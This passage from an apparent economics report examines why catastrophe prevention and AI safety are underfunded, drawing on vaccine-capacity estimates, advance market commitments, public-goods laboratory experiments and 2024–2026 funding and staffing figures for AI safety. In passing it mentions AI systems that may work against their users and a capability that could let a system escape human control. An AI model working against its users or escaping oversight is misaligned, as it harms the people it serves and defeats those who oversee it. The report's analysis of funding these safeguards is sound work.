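The returns to spending are even less certain than the risks. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, research on stronger systems, and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 per cent, or from 25 to 14 per cent if the company's normal course is assumed to be less dangerous. Gan describes these figures as results of a scenario built on judgements about risk, not estimates of the real chance of catastrophe.

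Spending on safety is also hard to define. Many proposals for making AI safer would also slow its development, so the delay to its benefits has to be counted along with the money spent. Lashkari doubts that making AI safer can be separated from slowing its development as neatly as in Jones's model. Gan notes that outsiders can more easily see how much computing power a company uses than distinguish its safety research from its research on more powerful systems.

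Low tractability could explain some of the neglect, particularly for AI, but it is a less convincing reason to spend almost nothing. Shulman and Thornley expect steeply diminishing returns, partly because precautions overlap. In their example, safer research practices and better monitoring would each halve a 1 per cent risk from engineered viruses. Whichever is adopted first removes half a percentage point, and the second removes only a quarter. A government that has spent very little should therefore still have its most effective options available. If nobody knows which options those are, it could fund research and small trials to find out.

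### What a month of pandemic was worth

By early 2021, COVID-19 was killing hundreds of thousands of people a month and several vaccines worked, so any underfunding of vaccine production could not be blamed on doubts about the danger or the method. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) estimated how much the world gained from factories and supply lines that could make the vaccines faster.

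They assumed that the pandemic did $1 trillion of harm a month, twice the International Monetary Fund's estimate of lost GDP, to allow for illness, death and missed schooling. They then worked out how much sooner the world would reach widespread immunity with more vaccine capacity. They valued capacity for 3 billion courses a year at $17.4 trillion, or about $5,800 per course of yearly capacity.

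That average overstates the value of adding more capacity, since the first factories do the most good. Capacity for another billion courses a year would have been worth $989 billion if it had opened in April 2021 and $576 billion if it had opened in July, or $576 to $989 per course. Manufacturers sold vaccines for $6 to $40 per course. At the top price, another billion courses a year would have brought them $40 billion in annual sales, about 7 per cent of even the lower estimate of the benefit.

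The benefit is a model estimate, unlike the prices, which are real. Counting only lost GDP halves the estimate, but an extra course is still worth at least seven times the highest price. The exact size of the gap between benefit and price is uncertain, but there is little doubt that it exists.

Free riding between countries probably played a part. Capacity for another billion vaccine courses a year in April would have brought rich countries to 70 per cent vaccination about two months sooner and the world five months sooner, so much of the benefit would have gone to countries that were not paying. But governments were spending about $1.5 trillion a month to support their economies, and rich countries would have saved a lot of money by ending that support sooner. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), Alex Tabarrok, one of the paper's authors, put total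 spending on vaccines at perhaps $20 billion. Success going unnoticed cannot explain the low spending, because voters were waiting to be vaccinated.

The contracts were part of the problem. A company that has promised a fixed number of doses at a fixed price earns the same whether it delivers in March or December, so it saves money by building a smaller factory and taking longer. Some commentators also believed manufacturers were already doing all they could. Castillo and colleagues replied that governments could test this by inviting companies to bid for contracts to build more capacity.

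### Paying for success in advance

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product that does not yet exist, or that nobody can yet make in large quantities. The buyers agree to pay a set price if the product meets an agreed standard. Without this promise, a company may fear that once it has built a factory, governments will use their bargaining power to push the price down to the cost of production. Unlike a research grant, the promise costs the buyers nothing if the product fails.

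The best-known example concerns pneumococcal disease, a bacterial infection that was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year, mostly in poor countries. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a vaccine fund. Companies that joined agreed to supply vaccine to poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose, and the fund raised the price to $7 for roughly the first fifth of the doses. The economist Michael Kremer, who helped devise such commitments, reviewed the scheme in 2020 with Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder. They reported that companies had developed three vaccines and that more than 150 million children had received them, saving an estimated 700,000 lives.

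Those are the effects of the vaccines, and the effect of the commitment itself is harder to establish. Two of the vaccines were already in late development when the donors signed, so the scheme is better evidence about getting companies to produce at scale than about getting them to invent. There was also no similar group of countries without the scheme to serve as a comparison.

Companies normally wait for approval before building large vaccine factories, which delays mass vaccination by at least six months. In the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments signed vaccine contracts before trials had finished. Marginal Revolution estimates that these contracts were worth $2.4 trillion if they raised capacity from 2 billion to 3 billion courses a year, but nobody knows whether they raised it that much. Castillo and colleagues recommend that governments pay up front for capacity instead of doses in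 a future pandemic. Governments would then lose money on vaccines that fail but get the successful ones sooner.

These commitments work best when buyer and seller can agree in advance on what counts as success. A vaccine has to pass clinical trials, but no equivalent test exists for a method of keeping very powerful AI under control. A buyer could offer to pay for progress on narrower problems, but could not yet write a contract for the method itself. Someone also has to make the commitment, which is itself a contribution to a public good. Italy and the United Kingdom put up about three quarters of the money for the pneumococcal vaccine.

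## Laboratory experiments on paying for shared benefits

Outside a laboratory, it is hard to tell a free rider from someone who doesn't think the benefit is worth paying for. Experimenters can avoid this problem by giving people real money and setting rules for how much each contribution is worth to everyone.

### The standard game

Four people each receive $10 and privately decide how much to put into a common pot. Every dollar in the pot pays 40 cents to each of the four, including anyone who put in nothing. The table shows what one player earns.

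| | The other three give nothing | The other three give everything |
|---|---|---|
| The player gives $10 | $4 | $16 |
| The player keeps $10 | $10 | $22 |

Keeping the money is $6 better in both columns, yet all four earn $16 if everyone gives and only $10 if nobody does. In general, a player who starts with z and gives b earns

(z − b) + r × (total in the pot)

where r is what each player gets back per dollar given, here 0.40. In a group of N people there is a dilemma if r is less than 1, so that giving costs the giver money, but more than 1/N, so that it makes money for the group as a whole.

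Experimenters usually repeat the game ten times with the same people, who know when it will end. Self-interested players would give nothing in the last round, so they would have no reason to build up goodwill in the ninth, and so on back to the first. They would therefore give nothing in any round, whatever the size of the group.

*Public good provision by large groups* (Weimann, Brosig-Koch and colleagues, 2019) reports that small groups typically start by giving 30 to 50 per cent of their money and then give less each round. Even with this giving, they usually miss out on more than 70 per cent of what they could have gained. One explanation, which Fischbacher and Gächter proposed in 2010, is that many people are willing to give as long as others do, but cut back when they discover that others are giving less than they are.

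In the standard model of voluntary funding, donors do nearly the opposite, giving less when others give more. If Fischbacher and Gächter are right, a visible early gift may attract other donors instead of crowding them out.

### Do larger groups give less?

Olson thought that larger groups were less likely to pay for shared benefits, but for decades almost all the experimental evidence came from groups of ten or fewer, because laboratories had few seats and paying a hundred people was expensive.

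*Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) reports 87 experiments with 1,908 economics students at two American universities, in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. The researchers rewarded most of the students with course credit. Each student had 50 tokens a round, and in most groups the ten rounds were several days apart. When each member got back 30 per cent of what they gave, the groups of 40 and 100 gave more than the groups of 4 and 10. When each got back 75 per cent, group size made no clear difference. In the groups of 100, members were still giving 30 to 40 per cent of their tokens in the later rounds, even though about two in five failed to log in and the software counted them as giving nothing.

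The credit scheme weakens this result. Isaac and colleagues scaled the credit so that every student could earn between 0 and 3 points, whatever the size of the group. Under their formula, giving everything at the 30 per cent return lowered a student's final grade by about 1.3 points in a group of four but by less than 0.1 in a group of 100. This smaller loss can't be the whole explanation for the large groups' generosity, because three groups of 40 that played for cash gave even more than those that played for credit.

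Diederich, Goeschl and Waichman (2016), in *Group size and the (in)efficiency of pure public good provision*, recruited 1,110 members of the general public to play a public good game online in groups of 10, 40 and 100. Groups of 100 were 10 per cent more efficient than groups of 10. Giving started at similar levels but declined more slowly in the larger groups. The share of people who gave nothing was the same at every group size, although participants expected more free riders in larger groups.

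Both studies mostly used returns of 30 per cent or more, far more than one person gets back from a gift to most real causes. Weimann and colleagues therefore tested returns as low as 2 cents per euro. They linked laboratories at four German universities and used a silent video connection to show players that the others were real. The 5,160 students who took part each had €1.20 a round for ten rounds. The table shows some of the results, with giving as a share of players' money.

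| Group size | Each member gets back, per euro given | The whole group gets back | Given in round 1 | Given in round 10 | Average over all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 cents | €2.00 | 41.8% | 12.6% | 26.9% |
| 20 | 6 cents | €1.20 | 25.3% | 4.5% | 12.0% |
| 60 | 2 cents | €1.20 | 26.3% | 2.8% | 11.1% |
| 100 | 2 cents | €2.00 | 32.1% | 3.7% | 13.4% |
| 30 | 12 cents | €3.60 | 37.4% | 14.8% | 25.6% |
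| 60 | 6 cents | €3.60 | 40.4% | 10.3% | 26.0% |
| 100 | 4 cents | €4.00 | 39.1% | 7.7% | 22.8% |

These results contradict Olson in two ways. Members of a group of 100 had almost no selfish reason to give when they got back 4 cents for each euro they gave, but they gave about as much as members of a group of eight who got back 25 cents. When the individual return was the same, groups of 100 also gave slightly more than groups of 60.

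The experiments support part of his argument. He expected large groups to do badly mainly because each member gets a smaller share of the benefit, and individual returns did matter a lot. In groups of 100, cutting the return from 4 cents to 2 reduced average giving from 22.8 to 13.4 per cent. Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, had already found that larger groups do worse when growth reduces each member's return. The fairest comparison is between groups that get the same total benefit from each euro given. When that benefit was €2.00, groups of 100 gave half as much as groups of eight. But there was little difference between groups of 20 and 60 at €1.20, or between groups of 30 and 60 at €3.60. In these data, the disadvantage of size appears somewhere between eight members and a few dozen.

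The experiments also barely test Olson's reasons for expecting small groups to do well. He had in mind groups in which one member gains enough to pay alone, or in which members know each other, talk and care about their reputations. Weimann and colleagues acknowledge that the standard game leaves all of this out. Its players are equal and anonymous, and none of them would gain by paying alone. The game is still a reasonable test of his prediction that large groups would do badly.

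A lower risk of catastrophe is worth as much to each person in a large population as in a small one, so the experiments that hold the individual return constant as groups grow seem most relevant. However, each person's return from preventing catastrophe is far smaller than any that experimenters have tested. If a dollar of safety work is worth $100 to the world's 8 billion people combined, the average person gets back about a millionth of a cent.

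Weimann and colleagues suggest that people give more when the gains from cooperating are obvious, which they measure by how far the return, r, exceeds 1/N, where N is the group size. Groups of 20 with a return of 6 cents and groups of 100 with a return of 2 cents have the same gap, 0.01, and gave similar amounts. They formed this idea from the first part of their data, then tested it on eight new combinations of size and return, where it did well. For a public good that benefits the whole world, the gap is practically zero. Their best-fitting equation implies that people would still give about 9 per cent at a gap of zero, where a gift does the group no net good. Some of the giving in these games probably comes from habit or confusion, so it may be unreliable outside the laboratory.

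### Reaching a target to avoid a disaster

In the standard game, every euro contributed helps the group a little. Avoiding a disaster may instead require a minimum total effort, and anything less is wasted. In *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) gave €40 to each player in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120, everyone kept the money they had left. Otherwise, they lost it with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

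Someone who pays €2 every round ends with €20 if the others do the same. If the group misses the target, someone who paid nothing ends with an average of €4 when the risk of losing everything is 90 per cent, €20 when it is 50 per cent and €36 when it is 10 per cent. Letting the disaster happen is therefore reasonable at 10 per cent but plainly foolish at 90 per cent. Yet most groups missed the target, including about half of those facing the 90 per cent risk.

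The failures at 90 per cent differ from ordinary free riding, because a player who expects the others to stop at €100 does better by paying the last €20 than by losing nearly everything. Players are instead tempted to pay a little less than a fair share and hope that others make up the difference. If several players do this, everyone loses, including those who paid in full.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes a repeat of the 90 per cent version in which players in some groups started with unequal amounts, from €20 to €60. The poorer players tended to give a larger share of their money than the richer ones. Olson had expected the reverse, with richer members bearing a disproportionate share of the burden. The results may differ because the group needed contributions from nearly everyone, so the rich could not pay for the whole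 benefit themselves and leave the others with no need to contribute.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports an experiment in which players could tell each other how they felt and what they expected to happen. Committed free riders ignored these messages, but groups still did better, mainly because cooperative players were less inclined to give up when the group fell behind.

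### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Players in that game knew exactly how much their group had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know. They put 400 students in Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student started with €11 to spend and a €20 reserve that they could lose but not spend. A player could buy up to ten chips at 10 cents each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each of the ten players. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15.

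If all ten players do the same thing, each of them earns the following.

| Chips bought by each player | Earnings |
|---|---|
| 0 | €16.00 |
| 10 | €20.00 |
| 15 | €32.50 |
| 20 | €30.00 |

A player who buys nothing while the other nine buy 15 each earns €22.75, which is less than the player would earn by also buying 15. Fear of the disaster has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination problem, in which people want to do their part as long as they expect the others to.

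In another version, a computerised wheel set the threshold anywhere between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had bought theirs. Once the group had bought 100 chips, each further chip lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which was worth 15 cents to each player on top of the usual 5 cents. An expensive chip was therefore worth €2 to the group but only 20 cents to the person who paid €1 for it, so players again faced a prisoner's dilemma. The group would have done best by buying all 200 chips.

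Players could first propose a group target and pledge an amount of their own, but neither was binding. Ten groups played each version.

| What players did not know | Average target proposed | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the threshold for certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151.9 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss (€10 to €20) | 149.1 | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold (100 to 200 chips) | 166.3 | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
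| Both | 167.0 | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

With an unknown threshold, players proposed more but bought half as much. Most groups bought fewer than 100 chips, which made disaster certain. Only four of the 20 groups lowered the risk at all, to between 80 and 93 per cent, and the spin of the wheel still brought disaster to all four. When the threshold was known, 98 per cent of players bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when only the threshold was unknown, 82 per cent bought fewer. Both failures in the first row happened because one person bought far fewer chips than promised.

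Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation. Barrett and Dannenberg's results suggest that, for technological catastrophes, finding out where the danger begins would help more than better estimates of the damage, which people often assume agreement must wait for. With AI, that could mean finding out which capability would let a system escape human control.

A rough estimate of the threshold may be enough for cooperation. If the threshold lies within a range of w chips, each additional chip in that range saves its buyer €15/w on average, plus the usual 5 cents. This exceeds the €1 price when w is below about 16. The range in the experiment was 100. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, a follow-up experiment by Barrett and Dannenberg, found that cooperation does depend on such a dividing line, succeeding when uncertainty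 is small and failing when it is large.

*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face only gradual harm. Warning people about a danger whose threshold is uncertain may therefore increase cooperation, but not by enough. Outside the laboratory, people do not even know the odds, such as how likely AI is to become dangerous at a given point. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some studies found that groups did better when they knew the odds, while others found no significant difference.

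Barrett and Dannenberg think that only a threshold set by nature would be credible, because everyone knows that crossing a limit negotiated by governments does not in itself cause a disaster. They recommend treaties that give countries a separate reason to join. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did this by restricting trade with countries outside it. Once enough countries had joined, staying out cost more than complying.

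### People who come later

The players in all these games bear the consequences themselves, but Hauser and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, studied a game in which later groups bear them. Five people shared a pool of 100 units, and each could take up to 20. If the group took no more than half, the experimenters refilled the pool for the next group of five; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. Since nobody in the first group gained from the refill, a selfish player would take the full 20.

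Most players limited what they took, but the pool almost always ran out because a minority took far more than their share. Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote on how much to take, and gave every member the median of the amounts proposed. Groups using this rule consistently preserved the pool.

Voting makes such a difference because it prevents a greedy minority from exhausting the pool. Suppose each person has a one-in-five chance of being greedy and taking 20, and otherwise takes 10. When the members of a group of five decide alone, one greedy member is enough to exhaust the pool, so it survives only if none of them is greedy, a chance of 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If they vote and everyone takes the median amount, the pool is exhausted only when at least three are greedy, so its chance of survival rises to about 94 per cent. Voting also reassured those who were willing to hold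 back only if others did.

Future people cannot vote or pay, but they may not need to if most living voters care about them a little. However, the vote in the experiment worked only when it bound everyone. A country can bind its own companies this way, but no electorate can bind companies worldwide. The players also fully understood what they were voting on when they chose whether to take less for themselves, whereas a voter who wants to protect future people from an engineered virus first has to find out which policies would work.

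### Volunteers and punishers

Diekmann's theory predicts that when one person's act is enough to protect everyone, individuals in larger groups are less likely to volunteer, and the group is more likely to end up with no volunteer. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested this with groups of different sizes in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*. Individuals did volunteer less often in larger groups, but the large groups ended up with no volunteer less often than the small ones.

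The reason is that people do not calculate as precisely as the theory assumes. In the earlier example, each member of a group of 100 should act with a probability of 1.6 per cent, which leaves a 20 per cent chance that nobody does. If kindness or error raises each member's probability to 5 per cent, the chance that nobody acts falls to 0.6 per cent. In a large group, even a slight tendency to act makes it almost certain that someone will. This is reassuring when any of many laboratories could report a faulty piece of equipment, but less so when any of them could start a dangerous project, because of the unilateralist's curse.

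Most of the remaining experiments test ways to keep contributions from declining. In the best-known, *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000), members of groups of four saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. Players paid to punish even when they would not meet the same people again and so could not profit from it. Where punishment was possible, contributions no longer collapsed, and in groups that stayed together they rose close to the maximum.

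Punishing free riders is itself a public good, because the punisher pays for it while everyone benefits when the free rider reforms. The standard theory therefore predicts that nobody will punish. People do so anyway, which suggests that anger at free riders can motivate them where self-interest does not. Punishment requires that members can see who contributed what and have some way to penalise those who held back. Both conditions are easy to arrange among four people at computers. Companies' spending on safety is much harder to see, but a later section describes the few industries that found ways to penalise careless members.

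### From students to companies and states

Many participants in these studies were students, and the sums were small. Players in the German experiments earned €15.23 on average for about 90 minutes, and the disaster in Barrett and Dannenberg's main game cost €15. The experimenters had also just given them the money, which people may give up more easily than their own. The study of the general public by Diederich and colleagues suggests that the basic pattern is not limited to students, but it doesn't show what a board of directors would do with $50 million.

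Directors and ministers also decide on behalf of others. In *Humans choose representatives who enforce cooperation in social dilemmas through extortion* (Milinski, Hilbe and colleagues, 2016), groups elected representatives to play the disaster game for them and could vote them out afterwards. They tended to elect selfish players, who gave little. The fairer representatives largely made up the difference, because the alternative was disaster. If voters and shareholders choose negotiators in the same way, experiments with individuals overstate how generous states and companies are. The outcome for the world need not be worse, but whoever is least willing to let the disaster happen bears the burden.

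The usual experiments last only ten rounds, so they may understate how long people keep giving. Isaac and colleagues ran two cash games of 40 rounds and one of 60, with experienced players in groups of ten. Giving declined more slowly than in ten-round games. It started at more than half of the players' tokens and fell to 6.8 per cent by the end of the 40 rounds and 19.2 per cent by the end of the 60. This suggests that people give for longer when they expect to deal with each other for a long time, as the leading AI companies may. Three games are too few to show how long the giving would last.

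The ten companies in the earlier example resemble a laboratory group more closely than the world's population does. Each would get back $20 million from a $50 million project, a return of 40 cents on the dollar. In earlier experiments with groups of ten, collected by Weimann and colleagues, average giving was about 30 per cent when the return was 30 cents and 54 per cent when it was 37.5 cents. These results are a poor basis for forecasting that companies will pay for half of the safety work that would benefit them as a group, because the percentages vary too much with small changes in the rules. Comparisons within one experiment, such as the finding that hiding the threshold halves contributions, are more trustworthy because everything else about the game stays the same.

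Laboratory players also know that the danger is real, because the experimenters tell them. Outside the laboratory, many people who give nothing towards preventing a catastrophe don't believe that one is likely. The experiments show that free riding and failures of coordination are enough to leave a shared benefit badly underfunded even when everyone understands the danger, but they can't show how much of the actual neglect comes from these problems.

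The largest omission from these experiments is competition. A player who gives generously in one round begins the next with the same amount of money as everyone else. But a company that spends more on safety than its rivals may begin the next year with fewer customers, less money from investors and an older product, so careful companies can be forced out of the market. The games also offer no prize for finishing first, the incentive that reduced precautions in the models of a race.

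## The money and people in AI safety

Nobody keeps an exact record of spending on AI safety, so any total depends on what it includes. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, put the 2017 figure at about $9 million. In March of that year Open Philanthropy, then the field's largest donor, gave OpenAI $30 million for general support. Counting that grant, Open Philanthropy's giving to technical safety alone came to $43.2 million. The total for 2017 therefore depends mostly on whether the grant to OpenAI, which went on to build some of the world's most powerful AI systems, counts as safety spending.

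### Adding up the grants

Later estimates mostly rely on the public grant records of the biggest funders. The careers charity 80,000 Hours used them to estimate about $40 million for 2019. The philosopher Toby Ord put 2020 at between $10 million and $50 million. Grant records miss most giving by individuals, universities and companies, and large one-off gifts distort them. In 2021 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, received a cryptocurrency donation of $665 million. Estimates of the field's funding over time depend on whether researchers count that gift in the year it arrived, spread it over the years in which the institute spends it, or leave it out.

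The best recent figures come from the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing people into the field and training them). It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

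Some of these commitments cover several years, so grantees will not spend all of that $1 billion in 2026. The figures are also hard to compare with older ones. Grant records put Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving in 2023 at about $46 million, apparently on a narrower definition, so part of the rise to $168 million in 2024 probably comes from counting more kinds of work. Public records also lag badly. The itemised grants that can be found from all funders, including governments, between 2024 and mid-2026 total about $335 million, which is less than Coefficient Giving says it committed in 2025 alone.

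| Funder | Amount | Period | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $168 million, $351 million, over $1 billion (expected) | 2024, 2025, 2026 | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Longview Philanthropy | Over $60 million, about $177 million | 2025, first half of 2026 | AI risk, mostly other people's money given on its advice |
| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion (planned) | 2026 | All its causes, including medical research |
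| Macroscopic | Up to $100 million (planned) | 2026 | All its causes, including animal welfare |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30–40 million a year | Recent years | Mostly AI risk, paid for by the investor Jaan Tallinn |
| Long-Term Future Fund | About $6 million a year | Until its current reorganisation | Small grants, many of them for AI safety |
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million | To mid-2026 | Public money for the institute since 2023 |
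| ARIA, a British research agency | $74 million | To mid-2026 | AI safety research |
| Canadian government | $36.5 million | To mid-2026 | AI safety programmes |
| US National Science Foundation | $20 million | 2023–24 | Research grants, including $5 million from Open Philanthropy |
| Australian government | $19.7 million | To mid-2026 | AI safety programmes |

The rows overlap a little because some of these funders give to the same pooled funds, but the money is still clearly concentrated. Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 70 per cent of what the philanthropic funders in the table, excluding the OpenAI Foundation, gave to AI safety in 2025. The five government rows add up to about $310 million over several years, less than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 alone.

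Bostrom's explanation for neglect implies that money follows once people take a danger seriously, and the order in which these funders arrived helps to test that. In April 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government announced £100 million for the taskforce that became its institute, and other governments followed. But hardly any large private donors joined them. Apart from the OpenAI Foundation, the big philanthropic funders in 2026 had been paying for this work since before ChatGPT. Free riding could explain this, or perhaps most rich people don't believe the warnings or don't know whom to pay.

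### Counting the staff

In 2022 about 400 people worked full time on AI safety, 300 in technical research and 100 in policy, governance and advocacy. By September 2025 the total was about 1,100, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in the other areas. The later count adds up estimates of the safety staff at 113 active organisations, based largely on their websites.

The estimate of 1,100 people leaves some out and overcounts others. It omits university researchers and Chinese institutes whose work bears on safety but who don't use the label, and it includes only 85 technical safety researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI combined. But it counts 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, where one member of staff thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant to advanced AI. Apart Research also appears twice in the technical list,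 with 10 staff in one row and 40 in another. The omissions are probably larger than the double counting, so 1,100 is best read as the number of people at organisations that specialise in AI safety.

Even if the count of people working in AI safety were doubled, the field would still be smaller than one AI company. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has about 5,300 employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. That is nearly five times the number counted in the whole AI safety field a year earlier.

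### Safety grants and AI investment

The gap in money is much wider than the gap in people. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed about $895 billion to computing capacity and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within 12 months. That $70 billion is about 70 times what the biggest safety donor expects to commit in 2026.

This ratio compares two different kinds of spending, so it doesn't prove neglect, though people often quote such ratios as if they did. The $70 billion pays for computers that also serve customers, and Anthropic earned $33.2 billion in revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Safety grants pay largely for people. Some of the company's computing power also goes to its own safety research, which the grant totals leave out. Under Samuelson's rule, the right amount to spend on safety depends on what the next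 unit of protection is worth, not on a fixed fraction of what the technology costs. A ratio of 1 to 70 could therefore be far too low or, if the danger were imaginary, too high.

Estimates of what protection is worth are a better yardstick, but they differ on whether the field is still short of money. Shulman and Thornley set aside at most $1 billion a year for AI in their American programme, while Jones called a sum 100 times larger straightforward to justify.

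### More projects than people

A field's absorptive capacity is the amount of new money it can spend well, given its people and organisations. In AI safety, funding has recently grown much faster than staff. Coefficient Giving's commitments will have risen about sixfold in two years, while the number of people in the field was growing by about 40 per cent a year.

A rough projection can start from 1,100 people in 2025, with the field continuing to grow by 40 per cent a year and each person costing $400,000 a year, including computing power and office space.

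| Year | People | Cost at $400,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1,100 | $440 million |
| 2026 | 1,540 | $616 million |
| 2027 | 2,156 | $862 million |
| 2028 | 3,018 | $1.2 billion |

On these assumptions, the field could not spend $1.2 billion in a year until 2028. A single funder is already committing about $1 billion. The rest has to go into multi-year grants, higher salaries, more computing power per researcher, or organisations that don't yet exist.

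In 2026, Coefficient Giving made more grants of over $20 million for preventing global catastrophes than in all its previous years combined. The largest for AI safety was $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that does alignment research under the computer scientist Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that may be working against their users, will receive more than $70 million over two years. A 2025 count put its staff at 10 people. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, will receive $68 million over three years, more than twice what Coefficient Giving gave it in the previous four, and plans to roughly triple its capacity.

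Coefficient Giving says limited staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. Its staff have to judge each proposal because safety research has no customers whose purchases would show whether it is good. About 70 of the foundation's staff work on AI safety, including a share of its administrators, so $1 billion a year is about $14 million per person. To cope, the foundation has shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. In one case, it discussed an institute that would bring leading mathematicians into AI safety and approved an initial $10 million for it 12 days later. Faster approval saves time but raises the chance of funding weak work, and outsiders will not be able to tell for some years whether that has happened.

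The second limit is in the field itself, where the foundation sees more promising projects than people to work on them. It has started Project Tailwind to find people who could found new organisations, and thinks many of them now work for AI companies. Hiring them would add to the people working outside the companies, but it may reduce the companies' own safety staff. Higher pay has a similar weakness in the short run. If two safety organisations bid for the same experienced researcher, the researcher earns more but the field gains nobody. Higher pay helps when it attracts people who would otherwise have done unrelated work, or persuades people to train for the field.

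Coefficient Giving, the main donor, says it will keep turning down many proposals, including good ones, to concentrate on its most important bets. So a small group whose approach it doesn't favour may be desperate for money while the donor itself urgently needs staff. The shortage of people is also partly due to earlier underfunding. Researchers and managers take years to train, so a field that employed 400 people in 2022 could not have had thousands of experienced ones in 2026, however much anyone was then willing to pay.

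Coefficient Giving expects a wave of new money and gives this as a reason to donate more now, because organisations need time to hire and plan before they can use it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting new pathogens, reached a similar conclusion about his own donations. If much more money will arrive next year, a dollar is worth more this year. In the standard model of voluntary funding, by contrast, a donor who expects others to pay gives less, because the model has only one period, in which any dollar can replace any other.

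### Donations that depend on a share price

Most of the expected new funding comes from the people and companies that build AI. In January 2026, all seven founders of Anthropic pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*, cited an estimate of about $3.7 billion for each founder, which would have made the pledge worth about $21 billion. By November the pledge was worth $112 billion, because Anthropic had sold shares to the public at $83 each.

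The listing turned a hypothetical fortune into one with a daily price. The shares began trading on 19 November 2026, opened at $111.50 and Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut* (2026) gives the first day's close as $97.17. Two trading days later they closed at $87.64. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, works out what was then on offer:

- Anthropic had put 5 per cent of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a company that it wholly owns. The stake was worth about $74 billion, and Anthropic had published no timetable for giving it away.
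- Employees had pledged shares worth about $23 billion at a price of $95, and Anthropic would add about $53 billion by matching their gifts, at up to three shares for each one pledged. Most holders cannot sell for up to 180 days after the listing.
- The founders' pledge comes on top of these. Anthropic's own filing calls such pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders may have to wait up to a year before they can sell all their shares.

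The fund, the employees' pledges and the matching gifts were together worth about $156 billion at $95 a share and $144 billion at $87.64. A $1 change in the share price therefore changes the total by about $1.6 billion, which is more than the whole AI safety field could have spent in 2026 under the projection above.

The other large pool is the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI. In October, La Nación's *La mayor donación de riqueza de la historia moderna* (2026) put the philanthropic capital connected with OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk at nearly $300 billion, more than three times the assets of the Gates Foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic were both expected to list before the end of 2026 when Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, discussed the listings in Smith's *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*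 (2026). Berger thought donors might give away around $40 billion a year if they spent a tenth of their new assets annually.

No one knows how much of this will go to preventing catastrophes. If the share were 1 per cent of $40 billion, it would be $400 million a year, somewhat more than Coefficient Giving committed in 2025. At 10 per cent it would be $4 billion, and the field would be short of people rather than money.

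The companies' announcements so far suggest that safety will receive a low share. Anthropic has promised $200 million to study and address the effects of AI on jobs, $150 million for fellowships that place people at non-profits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, a political group that argues for safeguards on AI, which Canelakes classes as policy spending, not charity. One of the OpenAI Foundation's first three programmes is "AI resilience", which covers the safety of AI models but also cybersecurity, biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people. The foundation is also spending $250 million on the economic effects of AI and, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026), $50 million on 163 local non-profits that provide services, arts and journalism. These may all be good causes, but counting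 them as safety money would badly overstate what the field receives.

Large donors are often slow to give. David Callahan, who edits a publication on philanthropy, told Transformer that many of the very rich give little at first because they are busy. Employees can also put their shares into donor-advised funds, which offer an immediate tax deduction but set no deadline for passing the money to a working charity.

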